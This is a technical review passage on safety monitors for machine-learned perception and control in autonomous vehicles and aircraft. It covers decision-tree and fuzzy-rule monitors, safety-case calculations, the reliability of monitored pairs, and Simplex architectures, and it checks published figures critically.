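Engineers can also learn the limits of an ODD from simulation. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, did so for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates from a camera image how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. They ran 500 simulated taxi runs, varying the time of day, weather and starting position. For each moment, they recorded whether the aircraft would stay within 2.5 metres of the line for at least 8 of 10 time steps, starting 5 steps later to give the system time to switch to another controller. They then trained a decision tree to predict this outcome from the conditions alone, without the camera image, because the network's reading of that image was in doubt.

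The decision tree raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons. The researchers examined those runs and found that the aircraft's own shadow was causing the network to make errors. Alarms became much rarer when thick cloud removed the shadow. Researchers in an earlier study had found the same fault by hand and largely fixed it by retraining the network on afternoon images. An alarm alone would have protected the aircraft at that moment, but engineers could also use the readable rule to decide which images to collect.

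With this monitor in place, the aircraft still left the runway in many runs near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the centre line. The tree could not predict these failures because its inputs did not include skid marks. After the researchers added them, the monitor raised an alarm after ten time steps on skid marks and passed control to a simulated human until the aircraft was clear of them.

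Adding inputs can make a monitor more accurate, but Torfah and colleagues point out that it also makes the monitor harder to understand. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025), which continues this line of work, decision trees learned for a car following another car had 100 to 200 nodes. Such trees are transparent by definition, but few reviewers would check one by hand.

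Nesterini and colleagues learn short formulas about how measurements change over time, with at most seven operators and conditions each. Ten formulas vote on each run, and a vote counts for more if the run satisfies or violates the formula by a wide margin. In the car-following simulation, the formulas predicted 53 of 69 unsafe runs on average. A majority vote of decision trees predicted none, yet it was right about 83 per cent of the 400 test runs because most of them were safe. One formula requires that, from some point after step 321, the image contain fewer than 38 black pixels. The researchers take this to mean that the car should not get too close to a black object. The leading car in the simulation is black, so a reviewer could see at once that the rule would be useless behind a white one. Nesterini and colleagues have not yet tested whether people who did not help design the formulas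 understand them.

#### Readable rules about unreadable quantities

*A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) applies a decision tree to the activations inside a network. The monitor adds up the activations in each channel of a layer, sorts the sums, and compares markers such as the largest and the median with the ranges recorded in normal operation. Noise in the image shifts many sums slightly, while a flipped bit in memory makes a few very large. For one detector with 75 layers, a tree needed only two markers from two layers. About 93 per cent of its alarms were right, and it caught 97 per cent of the errors.

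The researchers caused these errors by adding noise, blur, low contrast or memory faults, so the tree has no training examples of failures on clean images, such as a missed pedestrian. The tests also contained about two faulty cases for every fault-free one. If this ratio applies to the errors counted, the full version of the tree, which caught 98 per cent of errors and was right in 96 per cent of its alarms, raised false alarms on about 8 per cent of fault-free cases. At that rate, on a road where 1 image in 1,000 is corrupted, only about 1 alarm in 80 would be right.

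A reviewer can follow every step of a decision tree that uses values from a network's layers, but cannot compare a condition such as "the largest sum in layer 74 exceeds its normal range" with anything in the operational design domain (ODD). To help set the limits of use, a monitor needs quantities that reviewers can understand as well as rules they can follow.

### Learning fuzzy rules from a detector's mistakes

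Salvi and colleagues chose quantities that people already use to describe driving. They ran the object detector YOLOv5 on images from BDD100K, the driving recordings that Herd and colleagues used, and noted whether it missed an object in each. They described each image by eight conditions: the weather, the scene, the time of day, whether the image is blurred, whether its contrast is low, and numerical scores for brightness, contrast and clearness. They trained the monitor on 6,127 images and kept 2,626 for validation.

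The monitor learns from these records one at a time. It predicts whether the detector made a mistake, receives the true answer, and then updates its rules. If a record is similar to an existing group, the monitor adds it to that group and slightly shifts the group's prototype, the set of conditions at its centre. Otherwise, it starts a new group. It also merges or removes groups that contribute little to the predictions.

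The groups are fuzzy, which means that a record can belong to one partly. The degree of membership in group k is

$$\mu_k(o)=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{\lVert o-p_k\rVert^2}{\sigma_k^2}}$$

Here o is the record's list of conditions, p<sub>k</sub> is the prototype and σ<sub>k</sub> measures how widely the group is spread. Suppose brightness is the only condition, with a prototype at 110 and a spread of 20. An image has membership 1 at brightness 110, 0.5 at 130 and 0.1 at 170, so the group has no sharp boundary.

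Each group has a rule of the form "if the conditions are like prototype k, then the error score is a weighted sum of the conditions". Fuzzy systems of this type average the scores from all the rules, weighting each score by the image's membership in that group. If an image has membership 0.8 in a group whose rule gives a score of 0.1, and membership 0.2 in a group whose rule gives 0.9, the combined score is 0.26, and the monitor accepts the detector's output.

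The first half of a rule is easy to read because an engineer can look at a photograph that matches the prototype. The second half is harder to read because it consists of a weight for each condition and a constant, which adds up to 90 learned numbers across ten rules.

This monitor needs no access to the detector's internals, so engineers can keep training the monitor after they retrain the detector. The monitor's rules then change, and someone has to review them again. When the monitor's accuracy is acceptable, the system saves its state and prompts a person to inspect that state. In a car, the monitor would also need a source for the weather and scene, which the data set provided as labels.

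### From ten groups to an ODD

Training produced ten groups. The rules classed the detector as reliable in eight and unreliable in two, one with a prototype on a clear city street at night and the other with a prototype on an overcast city street by day. Salvi and colleagues then wrote an ODD specification in the format of ISO 34503, a standard for describing the operating conditions of automated vehicles. It permits city streets and highways at all three times of day, in clear, partly cloudy, overcast or snowy weather, but not in rain or fog. Two conditional statements exclude the unreliable groups.

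The specification is short enough for a reader to check, and it has several faults. Each exclusion covers only a single point. On clear nights in the city, for example, the specification forbids a brightness of 18.167 with a contrast of 2.18 and a clearness of 0.12, but taken literally, it permits a brightness of 18.2 with the same contrast and clearness. The engineers could have excluded every image whose degree of membership in the group exceeded a cut-off, but the specification does not include one.

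The lists of permitted conditions are also too broad. They allow 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, but there are only eight reliable prototypes, so at least 16 combinations in the ODD have no reliable prototype. A detector that works on a snowy street by day and on a clear highway at night may not work on a snowy highway at night.

The paper also gives one training record as an example of a misperception. Its brightness, contrast and clearness match the excluded night-time values almost exactly, but its labels are "highway" and "daytime". If brightness runs from 0 to 255, as is usual, a brightness of 18 would be extremely dark for a daytime picture, so one of the two entries is probably a mistake. The definition of a group also contains a slip. It includes all conditions with a membership above zero, but the formula never reaches zero, so every image would belong to all ten groups. Salvi and colleagues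 must have assigned images differently when they calculated error rates, perhaps to the nearest prototype.

In the validation test, the detector missed at least one object in more than 40 per cent of the images. The rules evidently class a group as "reliable" when a miss is less likely than not, which is a much weaker standard than a safety engineer would use.

### From a missed car to a crash

Salvi and colleagues used a template called ISCaP, the Integration Safety Case for Perception, to show that the detector is safe enough within this ODD. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues designed it in *The missing link* (2021) to connect the limit on crashes claimed in a car's safety case with the image errors measured in tests of its detector. One earlier template contained sample claims of both kinds, including that a detector finds traffic lights in 87 per cent of images, but did not show how the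 detector's performance affects the crash rate.

The top claim in ISCaP is a limit on the probability, per frame, that the car crashes because of a misperception. Engineers divide this probability among dangerous scenarios and keep an allowance for scenarios that they have not identified. For each scenario they write

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(dangerous misses | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and dangerous misses)

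A separate claim must establish that the list of dangerous misses is complete. Only the middle factor depends on the detector. Engineers split it by conditions that affect perception but not how the car drives, such as light or crowding, and weight each condition by how often it occurs. At the lowest level of the argument, they convert the probability of a miss in one frame into the probability of a dangerous series of misses. Each link in the argument is a formula, so when engineers retrain the detector, they can keep the structure and the test sets and recalculate only the figures that depend on the detector.

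Salay and colleagues analyzed a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, with a LiDAR detector that processes ten frames a second. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. The tracking software retains a car for 9 missed frames, and a collision then takes about another half second without braking, or 5 frames. The detector must therefore miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames for a collision to occur.

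They measured the miss rate only on frames with a car ahead. The detector missed the car in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones. After adding a margin for sampling error, they used rates of 6.7 and 11 per cent. By the binomial formula, the probability of 14 or more misses is then about 1 in 90,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 500 in crowded ones. Weighting these probabilities by how common each type of scene is gives 1 in 10,000.

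| Step | Salay and colleagues | Salvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames that end an approach to a stopped car | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| Probability of a dangerous misperception | 0.0001 | 0.23 |
| Probability that it causes a crash | 1 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
| Crashes per frame, upper bound | 0.00000022 | 0.00051 |
| Crashes per hour at ten frames a second | 0.008 | 18 |

The share in the first row assumes a stopped car every 500 metres. Even the lower of the two bounds, for the LiDAR detector, allows a crash about every 125 hours, far more often than human drivers crash. The calculation illustrates the method but would not justify putting the car on the road.

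Crowded scenes account for about nine-tenths of that bound, although the detector missed no more cars in them than elsewhere. This is because the sample of 67 frames leaves a wide margin of error. The margin should be even wider, since it comes from a normal approximation, which is poor when there are only three misses. An exact binomial interval would raise the upper limit from 11 to 15.5 per cent and make the bound on crashes about 16 times higher.

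The binomial step also assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for unusual cars, as it did for the faded signs in the taxiing example.

### Checking the numbers in the case

A car travelling at 40 km/h that meets a stopped car every 500 metres makes 80 approaches an hour. If the detector makes a dangerous error in 23 per cent of them and every such error causes a crash, there are about 18 crashes an hour. Salvi and colleagues present the figure as 5.1 in 10,000 per frame, which makes it look small. They leave the acceptable limit to the user and say that a safety expert must judge the result.

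The 23 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. In the later test of the monitor, the detector made hazardous errors in about 0.5 per cent of images, about 46 times lower. Margins for sampling error could not explain the difference, since they would add only about one percentage point in groups of several hundred images. The figure also does not match the share of images with any missed object, which was above 40 per cent. With a hazardous error rate of 0.5 per cent, the case would yield about 0.4 crashes an hour, which is still one every two and a half hours.

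The 0.5 per cent is also the wrong quantity for the safety case, because it is a share of all images, including those with no car ahead. ISCaP requires the share among images with a car ahead, as Salay and colleagues measured it. If a fifth of the images had a car directly ahead, the miss rate for such cars would be 2.5 per cent.

The case also lacks ISCaP's conversion from single frames to a series of misses. Salvi and colleagues mention the 14 missed frames but treat the single-frame rate as the rate for a whole approach. The conversion could change the result in either direction. If the detector misses the car in 23 per cent of frames, independently each time, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is about 40 per cent. If it misses the car in 0.5 per cent of frames independently, the probability is about 2 in 10²⁰. But if it misses the same 0.5 per cent of cars in every frame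 and always finds the others, the probability is 0.5 per cent. Engineers would need recordings of whole approaches, rather than separate images, to tell which of the last two is closer to the truth.

#### Groups without failures

Both teams use the same formula for the margin of error:

$$\Delta = 2.58\,\sqrt{\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{N}}$$

Here γ is the error rate measured in a group, N is the number of images in it, and 2.58 is the multiplier for 99 per cent confidence. If the detector made no hazardous errors in a group, γ is zero, so the margin is also zero. The group then adds nothing to the crash estimate, even if it contains only a few images.

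By the zero-failure bound, 60 images without a hazard support only the claim that the hazard rate is below about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The difference matters here because hazards were rare. At a hazard rate of 0.5 per cent, a group of 200 images has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The smaller the group, the more likely the formula is to score its conditions as perfectly safe. Jöckel and colleagues avoid this in their trees by setting a minimum group size.

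### How the monitor did as a monitor

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether the rules could catch the detector's errors as they occurred. They compared the fuzzy monitor with three other classifiers trained on the same conditions, and with one that raised alarms at random. An error counted as hazardous if the detector missed a car directly ahead. The table gives their results and adds columns for the sum of safety gain and residual hazard, and for the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random.

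| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Sum | Availability cost | Safety gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.0038 | 0.43 | 0.0016 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.0057 | 0.39 | 0.0022 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.0049 | 0.40 | 0.0020 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.0057 | 0.77 | 0.0044 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |

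Although the ODD excluded the worst conditions, the detector still made hazardous errors within it. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them, so its safety gain was zero. Salvi and colleagues argue that the ODD had left little to gain. The monitor's residual hazard was also among the highest, although they call it comparable with that of the other monitors and conclude that the fuzzy monitor can reduce residual hazard.

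None of the other monitors was clearly better than chance. The neural network caught most of the hazards, but only because it rejected 77 per cent of the images, and random rejection at that rate would have caught almost as many. It also cannot be the network that the researchers tested on all missed objects, because that one raised alarms on only 8 per cent of the images, and the errors they count afterwards do not affect whether a monitor raises an alarm.

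The sums in the table should all equal the detector's hazard rate, which does not depend on the monitor. They range from 0.0038 to 0.0057, partly, it seems, because Salvi and colleagues divided by different totals in different rows. They say that they used only validation images inside the ODD, 87 per cent of the total, or about 2,285. The fuzzy monitor's residual hazard would correspond to 11.3 hazards on that many images, but to exactly 13 on all 2,626. The decision tree's figures also fit 13 hazards among 2,626 images, while those of the neural network and naive Bayes fit 13 among roughly 2,290. Different totals do not explain the random monitor's row, whose figures imply only 10 hazards.

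By the same arithmetic, the fuzzy monitor raised 84 alarms. The detector had missed an object of some kind in 46 of these cases, so about 55 per cent of the alarms were right. This is at best a slight improvement on the 41 to 47 per cent expected from random alarms. The monitor caught none of the 13 hazards, but a random monitor with so few alarms would have had about a two in three chance of doing the same. The test therefore does not show that the fuzzy rules are worse than chance, though it does rule out that they catch most hazards.

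### Causes and missing conditions

A readable rule can still mislead about why the component fails. TaxiNet failed on clear afternoons because that was when the shadow fell within the camera's view. On a runway with a different heading, the shadow would cause trouble at another hour, so the rule would not transfer. A monitor that checked the sun's position relative to the aircraft might work on both runways.

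One of the unreliable groups in the fuzzy monitor raises the same question. An overcast city street by day, with a medium brightness of 111, seems an easy scene, but traffic may partly explain why the group is unreliable. Salvi and colleagues counted an image as an error if the detector missed any object in it, so a detector that finds 95 per cent of objects would make an error on 10 per cent of images with two objects and 64 per cent of images with twenty. City streets are busy by day, so the rule may reflect the number of objects rather than the light. The eight conditions do not include the number of objects or their distance, so the rules cannot separate the two explanations. Salay and colleagues made crowding a separate condition for a similar reason.

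Engineers can test this suspicion by comparing images with the same number of cars in different light. If crowding is the cause, the ODD should exclude heavy traffic, and the car may be able to drive on grey days after all. This kind of correction depends on a reviewer noticing that a rule looks odd, which may not happen.

The fuzzy rules therefore produced a useful draft of this detector's ODD, with error rates attached, but the monitor's alarms did not measurably improve the detector's safety. Before relying on the draft, engineers would have to replace the excluded points with ranges, remove the combinations that no data support, and test each remaining group on new images. To show that a group's hazardous error rate is below 1 per cent, they would need 299 independent approaches to a stopped car with no hazardous errors, or about 2,400 for all eight groups.

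## Claiming reliability for a component and its monitor together

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails once in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian and its monitor misses one failure in 100. Multiplying the two rates is not enough to justify a claim that the pair fails once in 100,000 encounters. Safety models already use combined figures. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumes that a car's driving policy, the software that chooses its manoeuvres, has a failure rate of one in a million when combined with a safety monitor, because showing so low a rate for the policy alone may be very hard. Somebody would still have to demonstrate the combined rate.

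The multiplication is correct only if the 1 in 100 is the conditional miss rate, the share of the component's own failures that the monitor misses:

$$P(\text{undetected failure}) = P(\text{component fails}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{component fails})$$

Engineers may have obtained their figure another way, such as by measuring the monitor in each kind of weather and averaging over the weather the car encounters. In this made-up example, fog disturbs both the detector and the monitor.

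| | Clear | Fog | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Detector failures | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Share of failures the monitor misses | None | All | 1% averaged over encounters, 50% over failures |
| Undetected failures | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The detector fails once in 1,000 encounters, and the monitor's average miss rate is 1 in 100. The pair fails once in 2,000 encounters, 50 times the rate obtained by multiplying those two figures, because half of the detector's failures happen in the one condition where the monitor is useless.

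Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, derive the size of the error. They call each occasion on which the component must respond a demand, and the monitor's chance of detecting a failure its coverage. Then

$$P(\text{undetected failure}) = p\,(1-\bar{c}) - \operatorname{Cov}(\theta, c)$$

Here p is the component's average failure probability, θ is its failure probability on a particular demand, c is the monitor's coverage on that demand, and c̄ is the average coverage over all demands. The first term is the simple product, 0.00001 in the example. Subtracting the covariance, −0.00049, from it gives 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

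The covariance can also be positive. A monitor that rejects all outputs in fog and no others has an average coverage of 1 per cent, but it catches half of this detector's failures. Popov and Strigini stress that the sign is generally unknown, so we cannot assume that the product is either a cautious or an optimistic estimate.

In perception, there are reasons to expect that a component and its monitor will tend to fail together. The monitor that Vardal and colleagues trained receives the same images as the sign reader it monitors, so a dirty lens affects both. A monitor with a different sensor is more likely to fail at different times or in different ways. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) notes that in bad weather a camera may miss objects, while a LiDAR may report objects that are not there because particles in the air reflect its pulses. A LiDAR monitor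 with that weakness would brake needlessly in fog, but it would not miss the same objects as the camera.

### Measuring the conditional miss rate

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of a detector's failures, testers need to see it catch all of 299 independent failures. A detector that fails once in 1,000 encounters produces that many in about 300,000 encounters. By the rule of three, 300,000 encounters without an undetected failure would show directly, with the same confidence, that the pair fails less than once in 100,000 encounters. Measuring the two rates separately therefore saves no testing if testers have to wait for failures to occur naturally.

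Engineers can get failures faster by deliberately causing faults, a method called fault injection. Popov and Strigini accept this method for memory corruption caused by cosmic rays, because engineers can expose the computer to stronger radiation with the same mix of particles. Faults then become more frequent, but there is no reason for the share that the monitor catches, called its coverage, to change unless a new fault arrives before the system has recovered from the last one. With design faults, however, the chance that a monitor catches an artificial bug may be unrelated to the chance that it catches a real one, and moving from one set of faults to another could in principle change the coverage to anything between 0 and 1. Digitally blurred images are artificial faults too, so a monitor that catches 97 per cent of the errors they cause may catch far fewer of the errors that the detector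 makes on sharp images.

Popov and Strigini conclude that a monitor's coverage is defined only for a specified component or range of components being monitored. This matters for learned components because developers retrain them often.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested the effect of retraining in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, while a separate, conventionally programmed monitor used LiDAR to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead and triggered emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version on the same 2,400 combinations of route, traffic and random seed until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed every trip with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before the crash. The table compares the second version with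 the fifth, which had the most training.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The extra training made the network a safer driver but made the monitored car slightly more dangerous, and the same happened at the other two traffic levels. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, and the monitor could prevent a smaller share of the crashes that remained. Engineers who reused the second version's coverage figures for the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels, but the actual rate was 0.174.

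These cars crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. In the replay, the monitor also could not cause crashes by braking needlessly. They conclude that engineers must assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network, which is the work that the multiplication was supposed to avoid.

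### A monitor that may be perfect

In *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2010) describe a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. They start from the Sizewell B reactor, which either of two systems can shut down. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its assessors required it to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might claim it has no design faults.

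Channel A is the complex one, and p<sub>A</sub> is the probability that it fails on a random demand. Channel B is the simple one, and p<sub>B</sub> is the probability that it is imperfect, where a perfect program, in Rushby's sense, is one that never fails. A finished program is either perfect or not, so p<sub>B</sub> needs an interpretation. Littlewood and Rushby imagine all the programs that comparable engineers might have written for the same task, and take p<sub>B</sub> to be the share of those programs that have at least one fault.

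The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect B never does. Therefore

$$P(\text{system fails}) = P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect})$$

The last factor is again the conditional miss rate, now for an imperfect B. Littlewood and Rushby set it to 1, the worst possible value, rather than trying to measure it. They therefore assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This conservative step leaves only the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

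Those two events are independent once p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are known. If A fails on a foggy demand, B is more likely to fail on that demand too. But whether B contains a fault is a fact about the whole program, the same on every demand, so A's failure today gives no information about it. The result is

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and engineers are 99 per cent sure that B is perfect, the system's failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. The arithmetic is the same as in the tempting argument, but the 1 in 100 is now the engineers' probability that the monitor has a fault. The monitor in the fog example is certainly imperfect, so p<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the bound is 1 in 1,000. The pair fails once in 2,000 demands, so the bound holds, but it doesn't account for the failures that the monitor catches.

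The bound also averages over two possibilities, that the monitor is perfect and that it is not. If a fleet whose cars all run the same monitor has a million encounters a day, the bound allows ten undetected failures a day on average. But there will be none if the monitor is perfect, and there could be as many as 1,000 a day if it is not.

### Objections to the argument

In practice nobody knows p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. Both channels may follow the same wrong requirement, like the 50-metre detection range that was too short for country roads. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a third number, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that the system always fails if there is one:

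$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B$$

P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are the assessor's estimates of the two probabilities when no common fault exists. Littlewood and Rushby consider 1 in 1,000 plausible for each of them and 1 in 100,000 plausible for C, in line with a recommended limit on such claims for British nuclear plants. The bound is then 1.1 in 100,000, and common faults account for ten-elevenths of it. Reducing both P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> tenfold would lower the bound only to 1.001 in 100,000. The argument therefore cannot support a claim of one in a billion unless somebody can justify a far smaller C. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that this may be a reason to distrust claims of such reliability in general.

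Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, suggest that the two estimates are less closely linked when they rest on different kinds of evidence. For software that must meet deadlines, engineers measure how often the complex channel is late, and use static analysis, which calculates a limit on execution time from the code without running it, to argue that the simple channel is never late. Burns and Littlewood propose that an assessor can treat the two estimates as independent, provided that the deadlines are right. The same reasoning could apply to a tested network and a formally verified monitor if the requirements are right.

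The estimate of P<sub>B</sub> is hard to check. Littlewood and Rushby derive it by listing what can go wrong with a formal proof. The specification may not express what its writers meant, the proof may not cover everything down to the code that runs, and the proving software may have a bug. Of a total of 1 in 1,000, they allot about 1 in 10,000 to the last and most of the rest to the other two. These figures are expert judgements. To reach 1 in 1,000 from a track record alone, by the formula that gave a probability of 11 in 12 after ten successes, a company would need 998 earlier monitors without a fault. If a final test reveals a single failure, the monitor can no longer be claimed to be perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would have the channel replaced entirely.

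#### Perfect at the wrong task

A monitor can also meet its specification and still give a wrong result. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second, but a monitor was designed to treat such rates as physically implausible and as a sign that a data connection had failed, so it triggered an automatic reset. Littlewood and Rushby say the monitor did not fail, because the fault lay in the property that its designers had chosen for it to check.

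They conclude that perfection is the wrong notion for such a property. A property is a model of reality, and engineers have to measure how often it gives the wrong verdict. The monitor's failure rate is then roughly the sum of the rates for its software and for the property.

The bound p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub> does not cover false alarms like the one on Flight 903. In an aircraft, where a monitor can only switch a component off, the monitor alone is responsible for false alarms, so a better component does not reduce their number. Littlewood and Rushby calculate that where a false alarm is dangerous, the monitor may need a probability of imperfection as low as one in a million for that kind of error, compared with about one in a thousand for missed failures. Where an alarm only prompts the pilots to check the fuel system, a much weaker claim is enough.

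### Which monitors can qualify

According to Littlewood and Rushby, aviation guidelines already suggest that a function needing assurance level A can combine a level C component with a simple level A monitor. If authorities extended this to learned components, a network developed to level C could serve a function whose failure would be catastrophic. It would then be very important to establish which monitors justify a claim of possible perfection.

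A short rule with a formal specification is the best candidate. Engineers can prove that a program implements the rule, or use tools that generate the program from the specification. The approach-path monitor for the runway detector, which compares six numbers with fixed ranges, is simple enough for either method.

The developers of a learned monitor normally know from their own tests that it misses some failures, so p<sub>B</sub> is 1 and engineers can't use this argument to claim credit for the monitor. The monitor may still be valuable, but engineers have to show this by measuring its conditional miss rate on the current version of the component.

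A monitor with readable learned rules falls in between. Engineers can prove that the software applies the rules as written, but not that the detector is right whenever the rules accept its output. The fuzzy rules for YOLOv5, for example, caught none of 13 hazardous errors. A claim that such a monitor is possibly perfect can therefore cover only what its rules state, such as "never use the detector in fog".

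That statement can still support a useful bound. Let q be the probability that the detector fails on a demand that the rule accepts, r the probability that the rule's implementation has a fault, and p the detector's overall failure probability. If the implementation is perfect, only the failures counted in q remain, and if it is not, there are at most p. So

$$P(\text{undetected failure}) \le q + r\,p$$

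With a rule against fog, the detector in the first table has q = 50 in 100,000 from its clear-weather failures. If r is 1 in 1,000, the second term adds 0.1 in 100,000. The total consists almost entirely of the detector's failures in clear weather, so the implementation of the rule hardly affects it, and only testing the detector in clear weather can support a lower figure. The rule means that engineers no longer need to know how the detector performs in fog, provided that the car can reliably detect fog.

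### The Simplex design

A monitor can help keep a system safe without judging whether a network's output is correct. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha introduced for control systems, an unverified high-performance controller runs the system, with a simple verified controller as backup. A monitor checks whether the backup can still keep the system safe from its current state, and switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not keep it safe.

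A car following a straight road at 50 km/h needs 23 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the road ten times a second, the car covers 1.4 metres between checks. The monitor must apply the brakes as soon as it finds an obstacle less than 24.4 metres ahead, because by the next check the car might be too close to stop. The proof that the car can stop in time does not depend on any assumption about the learned controller, which can output any command while the gap is larger.

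Researchers still favour the Simplex design. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models, and include a Simplex design in the layer that protects the system during operation. They also point out that noise and unfamiliar surroundings affect the description of the world that such checks rely on. In the example, the proof depends on a correct distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from the learned detector, the monitor also fails when the detector misses a pedestrian.

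Perception Simplex, which Sha and others developed, obtains the distance by other means. Its safety layer uses a conventional algorithm that groups LiDAR points into objects. Its designers proved that the algorithm detects any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the algorithm would be certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high up to 30 metres away. A car that reacts and brakes like the one in the 50 km/h example can stop within 30 metres from about 58 km/h, so that would be its highest provably safe speed. The safety layer brakes to a full stop when the learned detector misses an obstacle that matters.

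The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. The safety layer also has no information about where the lanes are, so it may stop for a vehicle parked safely to one side.

### Letting the monitor use the network's output

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce these needless stops by letting the two layers exchange information. When the safety layer finds a proposed action unsafe, it sends constraints, such as the position of a missed obstacle, to the learned planner and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes verification and brakes otherwise. Sending information from the safety layer to the planner cannot weaken the guarantee, because the safety layer still checks every action before the car takes it.

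Passing information from the network to the safety layer is more controversial. Standards for safety-critical software bar a verified monitor from relying on unverified output, but the safety layer in Synergistic Simplex uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

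Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph whose arrows show which function depends on which, and use it to determine which outputs the safety layer may use. The safety layer may use the output of a function that is independent of the monitored one, meaning that no path of arrows connects the two in either direction. It may not use anything upstream of the monitored function. For example, if the safety layer uses the same prepared images as the obstacle detector, a single fault in preparing them could defeat both. They also exclude functions downstream of the detector, because using these would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

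Lane detection meets the definition of independence. The theorem then states that if the obstacle detector fails while lane detection is correct, the fault cannot lead to an unsafe action, exactly as in Perception Simplex. If both fail, neither design has a guarantee. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault alone misleads the car's planner, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault also disables the safety layer. When both faults occur, the probabilities of an unsafe result are

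| Design | Probability | If f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) | 0.56 |
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) | 0.92 |

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal and compare lane detection to brakes, which Simplex designs also rely on. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger, since it may drift into oncoming traffic. The comparison is weak because engineers can verify brakes by conventional means, but lane detection is another learned function. The extra risk is marginal only if the two faults rarely coincide, and the definition of independence does not ensure that. It allows two functions to share an input, and in the system Bansal and colleagues tested, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR data. Fog could hide the lane markings and the parked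 car together. The safety layer's LiDAR algorithm might still detect the car but place it in the wrong lane and only release the throttle, where Perception Simplex would have braked.

The measured gains come from simulation. The researchers made the learned driver fail to respond to a parked obstacle by replaying its actions from a run without the obstacle, and they tested each design ten times per scenario.

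| Obstacle | Result | No safety layer | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the car's lane | Collisions | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| In the car's lane | Routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near the car's lane | Collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near the car's lane | Routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Using the lane estimate raised the number of completed routes from one to seven when the obstacle was no threat. The completed runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 without a safety layer. With an obstacle in the car's lane, every run ended when the car stopped. The researchers therefore tested requesting a new plan separately, in a simulator whose planner accepts constraints, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

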